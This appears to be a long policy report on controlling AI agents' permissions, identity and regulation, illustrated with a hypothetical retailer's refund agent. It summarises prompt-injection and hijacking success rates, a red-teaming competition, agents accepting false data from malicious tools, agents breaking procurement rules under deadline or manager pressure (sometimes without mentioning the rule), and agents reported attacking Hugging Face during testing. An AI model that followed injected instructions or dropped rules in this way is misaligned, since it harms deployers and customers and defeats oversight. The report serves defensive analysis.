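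Even a complete log of actions can mislead investigators. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's wide permissions to change contracts and approve payments. Because the log attributes these actions to a trusted agent, they look normal and the attack takes longer to discover. Keeping everything the agent read would help an investigator, but the agencies note that agents already produce very large and repetitive logs. The fuller log would also contain customers' emails, which are personal data that the retailer must protect.

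### When one agent passes work to another

Authority becomes harder to trace when agents give each other work. Suppose the refund agent asks the retailer's delivery agent whether the kettle's parcel was damaged in transit, and the delivery agent asks an agent run by the courier. The courier needs to know whether the request comes from someone entitled to the answer, but it deals directly only with the delivery agent.

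If the refund agent handed its own token to the delivery agent, the delivery agent could issue refunds, which it does not need to do, and the logs would attribute its actions to the refund agent. If the delivery agent used its own token, the courier would have no evidence that a customer had asked for anything. NHIMG, a group that publishes on machine identity, explains that OAuth can handle one party acting for another but does not fully settle what happens when agent A delegates to agent B, which then calls agent C.

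A better method is to exchange the token for a narrower one at each step. The refund agent would obtain a token that let the delivery agent ask about this parcel and do nothing else. An OAuth extension from 2020 supports this and can list the earlier agents in the chain. However, its rules require a service to base access decisions on the current holder and treat the earlier names only as information. The courier would also have to trust tokens from the retailer's authorisation server, which requires an agreement between the two companies.

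Kurtz and Krawiecka call each hand-off a potential gap in accountability. IMDA adds the case of one agent that acts for several people with different permissions. Systems built around a single user handle this case badly.

For now, the simplest protection is to restrict delegation. IMDA recommends that agents generally not be able to transfer their authority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would let agents delegate without approval only if the grant has an expiry time and the chain of delegation is recorded. The retailer could let its refund agent query other agents but never transfer its authority to make payments.

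### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. It sorts the risks into five classes, each of which could affect the refund agent.

| Risk class | How it might arise at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent's key also permits payouts |
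| Design and configuration | The software checks permission only at startup |
| Behaviour | The agent approves doubtful claims because its goal is to close complaints quickly |
| Structural | A false report from the delivery agent leads to hundreds of undeserved refunds |
| Accountability | Several agents contributed to a payment and the logs don't show which one made the mistake |

Their most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They leave organisations to classify each action by its likely impact and how easily it can be reversed. The refund agent is hard to classify. A single $60 payment is a small risk, but the agent reads personal data, and IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may call for human approval. Without limits, the agent could lose millions of dollars in a day and would clearly not be low-risk, so the limits may be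 what makes its use acceptable.

The agencies also ask whether an agent is necessary. Some repetitive tasks may be safer with a simpler tool, or not worth doing. For example, a web form could automatically refund orders under $30 without using a model that someone could hijack.

### NIST's work and Singapore's framework

American work on agent permissions is at an earlier stage. NIST launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in February 2026 to produce voluntary guidelines, encourage open protocols and fund research into how agents prove their identity. In the identity paper, published the same month, Booth and colleagues list candidate standards and open questions, including how to handle delegated authority and how to make logs tamper-proof. They plan a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products.

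The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on 10 November. The demonstration project was still at the planning stage then. It will start with agents inside an organisation, which the organisation can control, and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. It could therefore help the retailer run its refund agent, but not deal with the agents that customers and fraudsters send.

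In the meantime, NIST has published a related blog series. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), posted in August, reviews poor identity practices that respondents to the paper had raised. NIST says many of these problems have troubled identity systems for decades. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October.

NIST's guidance on access tokens, completed on 15 September, is the most finished work so far (NIST, 2026). It covers how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). The guidance applies to tokens in general, so it would help protect the refund agent's token from theft, but it doesn't settle what that token should allow the agent to do.

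After the break-ins during model developers' tests, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA also issued ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to deployers.

Singapore's framework gives deployers more practical guidance today. IMDA first issued it in January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), and published version 1.5 on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It asks organisations to limit risks in advance, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and prepare users for their role. Its case studies show how companies limit what agents may do. Dayos, which sells business automation, lets an agent resolve about 60% of its internal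 IT requests, such as password resets, on its own. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to permissions.

The case studies in IMDA's framework are the companies' own accounts and contain little evidence about how often the controls stopped an attack. But they show that firms can already build such controls, which is evidence against the complaint that the advice is impractical.

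None of these documents is binding, so a retailer that gave its agent a secret key and no spending limit would not break any rule in them. It might still break a law, for instance if the agent leaked customers' data.

### Whether voluntary guidance can reach the unwilling

Critics object that voluntary guidance affects only those willing to follow it. A careful retailer would probably have limited its agent without the advice, which a careless one may never read. Hacking groups that run their own agents will ignore it, so victims must depend on limits in their own systems and on how far the law lets service owners turn agents away.

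Supporters reply that guidance often gains legal weight over time. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, industry adopts NIST's identity guidance, regulators refer to it, auditors ask about it, and eventually lawyers cite it in court as the standard of reasonable care. IDMWORKS has an interest in clients believing this, but the mechanism is plausible. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care over its chatbot. If a hijacked refund agent leaked customers' records, the customers' lawyers could ask why the retailer had ignored advice from six national security agencies.

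Data protection law offers a quicker route because it already requires organisations to have security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art. The ICO could treat a shared, permanent key as inadequate without a new statute, citing guidance that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to write.

Contracts can make the same controls compulsory. IMDA advises deployers to agree security obligations with their suppliers and ask for features such as restricted keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects NIST's standards for agents to influence procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions. As a precedent, the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, binds merchants mainly through their contracts and already requires least privilege, individual identities and logs for systems that handle card data.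 A refund agent that never sees card numbers may fall outside the standard, but card networks could extend the same approach to any software that can issue a refund.

Auditors can check a general requirement with specific tests. AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, includes a control to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions", but Joshi and colleagues note that it leaves companies to work out how. An auditor could ask the retailer's agent for a $101 refund, or for another customer's order, and see whether the software blocks the tool call. The auditor could easily repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

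This hardening is not automatic, and it can take years. In April 2026, three American banking regulators issued guidance on managing the risks of models. They left agents out of it, as Joshi and colleagues point out, but reminded banks that they remain responsible for systems the guidance does not cover. A standard of care also works only after someone has suffered harm and found a defendant worth suing. Insurers, auditors and a card contract will put pressure on a retailer, but a fraudster running an open-source agent at home has none of these.

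## The case for new duties on developers and a register of agents

Because guidance won't influence everyone, supporters of new legislation want the law to impose duties on the companies that train the models, and want agents to carry an identity that outsiders can check. They think existing law and voluntary controls are inadequate because model developers have the most effective means of preventing misuse and outsiders can't see which agents are running.

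Unlike a retailer, a developer can train a model to resist injected instructions, screen what its users ask for, and close an attacker's account, as Anthropic did with the hacking group that used Claude Code. Developers can also leave protections off, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A legal duty could stop them from doing so.

During the same break-in, Hugging Face could tell that agents were at work but not whose they were. A follow-up investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents carried out the attack and more than 1,200 used the message board, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Companies may not even know about the agents on their own networks, since an employee can start one, or a supplier can build one into its software, without drawing attention to it.

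### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an outsider can find out about 30 AI systems, using public documents and correspondence with the developers. Each system had to act with considerable autonomy, matter to the public or the market, and be available to customers. Twelve were chat products with agent features, five operated a web browser, and 13 were platforms for business workflows, the group closest to the refund agent.

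The index records no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of its 30 systems, and no testing by an outside party for 23. Of the 13 systems with the most autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent's behaviour. Developers may have run tests without publishing the results, and the index describes the market at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published long accounts of what their agents did, but only after break-ins. A retailer choosing a refund agent in 2025 would usually have had no published results to compare.

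### Identifiers for agents

The idea of giving agents an identity that outsiders can check goes back to two 2024 papers. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed identifiers showing which agent is involved in an interaction, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. Chan, Kolt and colleagues developed the proposal for identifiers in *IDs for AI Systems*. They would give one to each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, much as each aircraft has its own registration as well as a model name. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up, for example, its safety certificates and whom to contact if it malfunctioned. Chan, Kolt and colleagues thought identifiers would be most worthwhile for systems that can make payments or contact people.

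Engineers have since built parts of this. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, lets an agent sign its web requests so that a website can check which company operates the agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, which was unusual among the agents in the index. GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, has launched an Agent Name Service that ties an agent's identity to a domain name. But these schemes are voluntary, so they identify only agents whose operators choose to take part.

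### Senator Warner's register

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, would make registration a condition of access to large platforms. He released a draft of his AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. It is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes the draft as a consumer protection measure that is also meant to increase competition. DLA Piper (2026) connects it with Warner's earlier legislation. His ACCESS Act of 2019 would have required companies to register before managing people's accounts on large platforms on their behalf.

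The bill would require platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers to provide an interface through which a customer's agent could shop, post and change settings on the same terms as the customer. Before using the interface, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. The June draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would allow the FTC to let providers register by vouching for themselves. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration.

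The draft also creates a duty of loyalty. An agent could not benefit itself at its user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions and reasonable expectations. It would have to act with ordinary prudence, keep records of its actions, and delegate its authority only with the user's specific permission. Users could not waive these protections. The FTC could remove a provider from the register for violations, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

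Platforms could refuse agents that repeatedly facilitated fraud or whose providers had not registered. They could also set security standards, but a platform that excluded an agent for failing them would have to report its reasons to the FTC, and the provider could appeal. These rules partly serve competition, because they make it harder for a platform to use security as an excuse to block a rival's agent.

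The draft does less to address misuse. It would have a group of federal agencies develop proposals for preventing harm to businesses and the government when agents act because of "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the draft does not specify who bears the losses when someone manipulates an agent through prompt injection. The firm also says that compulsory access could give attackers more ways into a platform.

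### The Stop Rogue AI Act

US Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want organisations to know which agents are on their networks. In early September 2026 they introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would give NIST a year to write standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting off agents.

According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026), the standards would help an organisation keep a continuous inventory of its agents and verify who built and operates each one without relying on the supplier's word. The organisation would also watch for prompt injection and data theft, and be able to revoke an agent's access at any time. Sabin (2026) adds in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that the standards should cover tamper-proof logs.

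Most organisations could ignore these safeguards, because the bill would require only federal agencies and their contractors to build them into how they buy and deploy agents. Gottheimer said that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country" (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). The comparison is too strong, because driving without a licence is illegal, whereas a private company with no federal contracts could keep running unidentified agents.

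The bill's supporters include GoDaddy and two security companies, Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, all of which could gain business from it. Infoblox, which specialises in the domain name system, particularly welcomes standards built on that system. Their support is good evidence that companies could build such controls, but weaker evidence that the controls would be worth their cost.

### Testing and shutdown powers

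Four other bills concern the most powerful models, whether or not those models run inside agents. None has passed either chamber.

| Bill | Who is covered | Main duty | Enforcement | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) | Developers releasing models with capabilities that pose serious national risks | Give the National Security Agency (NSA) access 21 days before release; enter the model in a public register | Attorney General; at least $100,000 a day for withholding access | Introduced July 2026 |
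| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Developers whose models exceed a set amount of training computation | Submit the model to Energy Department testing before release | Energy Department programme; fines of at least $1 million a day | In Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations; duties grow with company size | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; undergo outside audits and, for the largest, licensed assessment | Attorney General and participating states; up to $1 million per violation per day | In House committees since July 2026 |
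| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Report incidents; be able to stop a model or cut off users | Homeland Security can order a shutdown; up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Introduced July 2026 |

The bills would give the government different amounts of power over a model's release. Warner's Secure AI Development Act would let the NSA examine a model but not block its release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the agency could only offer guidance, and that a developer would not have to wait for the tests to finish. S. 2938, a stricter bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make release conditional on compliance, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal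 oversight into frontier AI*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to use private assessors licensed by the Commerce Department. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified had inadequate protection, unless it had recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. That would give assessors a reason to be strict even though the developer is their customer. The commerce secretary could also issue emergency orders if catastrophe looked imminent, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

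A test shortly before release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked during internal testing. The FRONTIER Act would address this better because it requires developers to cover in their plans how they decide whether to use a model internally. It would also count losing control of a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was harmed. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* gives the deadline for reporting such incidents as 72 hours. OpenAI went public about two days after its security alert, so the deadline alone would have changed little. The bigger failure was missing the warning signs that began in late May.

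The bills also define dangerous models differently. The FRONTIER Act sets a threshold for the number of calculations used in training, which the Commerce Department could raise but not lower. If developers find ways to train a dangerous model with fewer calculations, the rules might not cover it. The Secure AI Development Act avoids this problem by basing its definition on what a model can do, but a developer may not know whether its model is covered until the government has written and applied the tests.

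Shutdown powers work fastest and can do the most collateral damage. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Homeland Security could order a company to slow a model as well as stop it. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* adds that companies would need to be able to end a user's access or suspend a risky use. Those narrower powers matter to deployers because an order that took down the model behind the refund agent would leave the retailer's clerks with 1,000 claims a day, or about 50 hours of work at three minutes each.

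### After the November elections

Congress was reluctant to pass any of these measures in 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that September. The White House preferred a voluntary accord that commits companies to internal controls and outside auditors. The leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September.

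Democrats then won control of Congress and will take over in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats plan legislation on independent testing and on when AI companies are liable for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Control of committees will also let them compel executives to testify, which could reveal more about agents even if no bill passes.

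President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as a chance for lighter rules that both sides could accept. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters, in the article Claims Journal carried, that legislation is more likely than people expect. A crisis could build support for it, or Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year. Standards like those in the Stop Rogue AI Act seem to have the best chance, because the bill has a Republican sponsor and would let most businesses decline to follow them.

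No state appears to have enacted a general law specific to agents. In September 2026 California created one scheme to certify independent AI evaluators and another to register AI auditors, but neither creates a register of agents. Another new Californian law stops employers from leaving decisions on discipline and firing to AI alone, whether or not the AI is an agent. Other states have concentrated on the developers of powerful models. Those laws could be vulnerable, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that an earlier bipartisan draft in Congress included a three-year restriction on state rules.

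### What the bills would do about refunds

Warner's register would not include the retailer's refund agent, because that agent works for the retailer, not a consumer. The retailer would not be a covered platform either. With annual sales of $500 million and an average order of about $60, it handles roughly 8.3 million orders a year, so it can't have the 50 million customers required.

The duty of loyalty would matter if a much larger shop paid the provider of a customer's own agent for quick settlements, and the agent therefore accepted $40 for the cracked $60 kettle. The provider would benefit at the customer's expense, and the customer could complain to the FTC. But the shop's refund agent would owe the customer no such loyalty. If its instructions were to refuse valid claims, the customer would still depend on consumer law.

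The Stop Rogue AI Act could help the retailer find a forgotten agent that still had a working key, but NIST's standards would be optional unless the retailer sold to the government. Listing an agent in an inventory also wouldn't prevent it from paying a false claim.

The testing bills would cover the refund agent only through its model, and refund fraud is small by their standards. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for property losses is more than $1 billion from a single incident. A hijacked agent paying out $5.2 million a day would take more than six months to cost one retailer that much. But if an attacker found a weakness in a model that 200 such retailers used, their combined losses could pass $1 billion in a day. This shared risk is a better argument for duties on developers than any single retailer's losses, because no retailer can see or fix a weakness they all share.

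Warner's bill is harder to apply to the fraudster who files 50 false claims a day. An agent that lies for its user is still loyal to that user, and the bill's duties protect users, not the people they deceive. The fraudster could also avoid the registered interface by having the agent fill in the ordinary claim form through a web browser. Davis Wright Tremaine observes that the bill does not address agents that operate a browser as if they were the user.

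Combining identifiers with account suspension might work better. If each claim carried an identifier that led to the model developer, the retailer could report the false claims and the developer could close the fraudster's account. Without the identifier, the retailer would not know which company to contact.

### The main objections

Criminals will not register, and a fraudster who did could use a stolen identity. Supporters answer that a register helps service owners recognise honest agents, which leaves fewer to investigate. Suppose customers' agents submit 200 honest claims to the retailer each day, and the fraudster's agent adds 50. If only 2.3% of the honest agents carry verified information, which is Arkose's figure, about one in five claims from unidentified agents is the fraudster's. If 90% of honest agents registered, that share would rise to about 70%, and the retailer could ask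 every unidentified agent for more proof. This works only if nearly all honest agents register and the retailer can tell agents from people, because otherwise the fraudster's agent could pass as a human customer.

Self-registration is a weak point too. If a provider could start work as soon as it had vouched for itself, a fraudster might have up to 180 days before anyone checked. At $3,000 a day, the fraudster could take $540,000 in that time, although a platform that noticed the fraud could cut the agent off sooner.

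Once a model is openly released, its developer can't recall copies on private computers or cut off a fraudster by closing an account. Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer has only one chance to withhold it. For agents already outside a developer's control, Chan, Ezell and colleagues looked to other companies that an agent depends on, such as those that rent out computing power or provide its tools. A small model on a home computer might need no rented computing, but it would still have to contact the retailer to make a claim. The developer's duties therefore can't replace checks by service owners.

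Broad definitions could also cover ordinary automation. The June draft of Warner's bill defines a covered agent as software that a user authorises to deal with a large platform, and does not require the software to use AI. It also treats people who run an agent only for themselves as providers. A hobbyist whose short script downloads receipts might have to register with a federal agency to use the new interface. One reply is that companies would design their software to fall outside a narrow definition. A better answer may be to keep the definition broad but reserve the heavier duties for agents that can spend money, change other people's records or contact strangers. Chan, Kolt and colleagues thought identifiers were most justified for a similar group of agents.

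A register could threaten privacy if it linked a person to everything their agents did. Under Warner's draft, providers would have to register, but most of their users would not. Providers could not use customers' data for advertising, and users could have records deleted. But anyone who ran their own agent would appear on the register by name, unless the FTC allowed pseudonyms. Deletion could also help a fraudster, who could tell an agent to erase the evidence. A possible compromise is an identifier that reveals only the provider. The provider would hold the user's identity, as a phone company holds the name behind a number, and disclose it under a court order.

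Large firms can pay for lawyers, audits and certificates more easily than small ones, so new duties may entrench them. The thresholds in the testing and shutdown bills partly avoid this. The FRONTIER Act would not require a start-up that builds refund agents on another company's model to hire an assessor. But the Act's audit duty applies only to developers that have both spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale could avoid it.

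Warner's bill, by contrast, imposes duties on agent providers of any size. Its supporters can argue that small providers would gain more than they lost, since the largest platforms would have to admit their agents on fair terms. That depends largely on what certification costs and how quickly the FTC handles appeals. A new company with a single product may run out of money during a year-long access dispute that a large platform can afford.

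## Whether permissions and human approval hold up in practice

Companies can already limit an agent's permissions and have a person approve its important actions, even if Congress never creates a register of agents. Most of the guidance and many of the bills rely on at least one of these safeguards, and researchers have now tested both. Limiting permissions works well when the harm requires a single forbidden action, but less well when it results from several permitted ones. In the best experiment so far, human approval worked poorly, especially when one person had to approve many actions in a row.

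### How often hijacking succeeds

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an early test of prompt injection, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks, during which they read material containing an attacker's instruction. The strongest previously known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks and tested them on the rest. The strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time.

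That model is long out of date, but the gap between the two figures still matters when interpreting safety tests, because a model that resists every published attack may fail against a new attack written specifically for it.

In a later competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts at such attacks on 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to its user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI, which helped analyse the data, reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that at least one attack succeeded against each model. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that call tools, as the refund agent does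 (4.8%), than against those that operate a screen (3.1%) or write code (2.5%).

These averages include many clumsy attempts, so they understate the danger of an attack already known to work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The few attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. If criminals shared such a message, a retailer's risk would be far higher than 0.5% per email.

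The best models of 2026 are much more resistant. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents that could also use a web browser, and published the July results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model. No attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5 when an automated check reviewed each action, and about 0.09% succeeded without the check. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with the company's own check switched on and 19.03% with full access.

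Anthropic paid for this comparison with a rival, and OpenAI released a new version of its check shortly before the results came out. The attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and CAISI's experience suggests that attacks written for Opus 5 would succeed more often. Even without these limitations, no successes in 720 independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

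Other tests also show an improvement. According to The Decoder, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that adding safeguards around Opus 4.5 in a browser cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. But progress has not been steady. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic disclosed this quietly under a reassuring headline.

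A deployer that chooses a cheap model may get little of this protection. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports a November test of models that write compliance documents from supplied material. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and more than 83% of the time against three small open models. Four kinds of attack each succeeded against Sonnet 5 at most 5% of the time, so other kinds must have succeeded much more often to produce its average. A buyer who tested only those four would overestimate the model's safety.

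### Why limits matter when attacks rarely succeed

Suppose 1% of attempts to hijack the refund agent succeed, and an attacker sends 200 emails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 200 attempts | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
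|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 10% |

Repeating an attack can make it more likely to succeed, but by less than if the attempts were fully independent. CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of working on each attempt, nearly all would have worked at least once in 25 attempts, so some must have kept failing. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a screen. One attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts raised this to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

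The 87% figure may therefore be too high for an attacker who keeps resending one message. The calculation is more accurate for a skilled attacker, who changes approach after each failure. In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

A ceiling on refunds remains worthwhile even with a very good model. Without one, a hijacked refund agent could pay out about $5.2 million in a day. Suppose an attacker sends 200 emails, each with a 1% chance of hijacking the agent, and any successful hijack does the maximum damage. The expected loss is then about $4.5 million. A model that is ten times harder to hijack reduces this to roughly $940,000. If the retailer keeps the weaker model but limits refunds to $45,000 a day, the expected loss is about $39,000.

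The ceiling does nothing to protect customers' records, which still depend on letting the agent see only the current customer's orders.

Limits also help when the attacker gives the agent no instructions. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) tested six models with tools that became malicious after the agent had reason to trust them. The models mostly ignored instructions to send data to an outsider, but they treated false data from the same tools as true. Even the most resistant model was wrong in about three tasks out of five. If an attacker took over the courier's tracking system and marked every parcel as lost, the refund agent might have what looked like a good reason to pay each claim. Its permissions would allow each payment, and only the limit on the daily total would stop the agent.

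### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A spending ceiling works because it counts what the agent has already paid. Most permissions don't take earlier actions into account. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that this is a basic weakness, because many violations, like the hypothetical account theft by injected email, result from a sequence of actions rather than any single one. They call this sequence the agent's path.

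Suppose the retailer has a second agent that reports faults to manufacturers. It has permission to read complaints and orders, so that it can count the faults, and to email suppliers. After a bad batch of kettles, it sends the manufacturer a spreadsheet of 300 complaints, including customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. The agent has stayed within its permissions, but the retailer has probably broken data protection law. This can happen without anyone hijacking the agent, although someone posing as the manufacturer could also ask for the same file.

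Kaptein and colleagues propose a "policy engine", a form of per-action authorisation that also considers what the agent and the organisation's other agents have already done. Each rule produces a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control is the special case in which a rule depends only on the agent and the type of action.

Their rule against leaks scores only actions that would send something outside. The score is the rating of the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, divided by the highest possible rating. If the retailer rates customers' addresses at 4 out of 5, the fault agent's email scores 0.8. If the agent had read only stock counts, rated 1, the email would score 0.2. The retailer could let anything below 0.5 through and hold the rest for a person to check.

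The engine combines rules by calculating the chance that the action breaks at least one of them. Scores of 0.8 and 0.3 combine to 1 − (0.2 × 0.7), or 0.86. The formula treats the rules as independent, and it becomes stricter as a company adds rules. If ten rules each scored an email at 0.1, the combined score would be 0.65, so the engine would hold an email that none of the rules would have held alone. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

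Kaptein and Khan are convincing about the weakness, and the espionage group that split its attacks into innocent-looking tasks had already exploited a version of it. The remedy is less well supported. They report no experiments, and the scores in the product they describe express how serious a concern is rather than a measured probability. They also work for Kyvvu, the company developing that product. An agent that can write and run its own code might send data by a route the engine doesn't watch.

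The leak rule would also produce false alarms. It applies once the agent has read customers' addresses, whether or not the email contains them, so it would hold a report that only said how many kettles had leaked. In this example, the retailer could more simply give the fault agent a copy of the complaints without names or contact details.

The argument for the engine is stronger where no single agent's permissions can solve the problem. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a financial firm that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. Its advisory agent may read about a deal and its trading agent may trade, but the advisory agent must not pass work to the trading agent after reading about the deal. Only a program that tracks the sequence of actions across both agents could catch this violation.

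### Rules that exist only in the agent's instructions

A retailer without a policy engine might simply tell its agent never to send customers' details outside the company. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested how well agents follow a rule in their instructions when breaking it would save money. They had each of 12 models act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The instructions included an environmental regulation that favoured certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

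The researchers varied the wording of the regulation and the size and likelihood of the fine, and ran each combination 25 times. Overall, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. Reactions to the same rule differed widely among four of the models.

| Model | Rule as a command, no fine mentioned | Same command, small and unlikely fine | Rule as a neutral statement, no fine mentioned |
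|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

Mentioning a small fine made some models less likely to comply, apparently because they treated it as a price. Breaking the rule saved $2,400, and the fine was also $2,400 but was described as "unlikely". Okamoto and colleagues took that to mean a chance of about 20%, which makes the expected cost $480. Gemini 3 Flash went back to complying every time when the fine was large and likely. For models that behave like this, they suggest leaving the amount of a fine out of the instructions.

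Pressure from people inside the company had larger effects. When a manager gave blanket permission to choose any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. An urgent deadline was worse, reducing every model's compliance to 9% or less with the neutral wording and a small fine. The researchers then added an instruction to obey all laws regardless of what the user asked. Qwen's compliance returned to 100%, but none of the other 11 models got above 45%.

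An ordering system that rejected uncertified suppliers would stop both misuse by a manager who tells an agent to ignore the law and misbehavior by an agent that drops a rule because somebody is in a hurry.

The overall figures probably make the models look worse than they are. In one of the three wordings, the agent was told that the regulation was not mandatory, so few people would call its choice of a cheap supplier a violation. The study also covers only one rule and one simulated purchase, and 10 of the 12 models were open models that companies can run themselves. The differences between models under identical conditions are more informative. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted these differences, so a deployer would have to run its own tests.

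In 96% of 6,743 violations, the agent mentioned the regulation in its explanation, so a search of the logs would find most of them. But Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash, two of the most compliant models, had the highest shares of violations in which the agent never mentioned the regulation.

### What people catch when they approve actions

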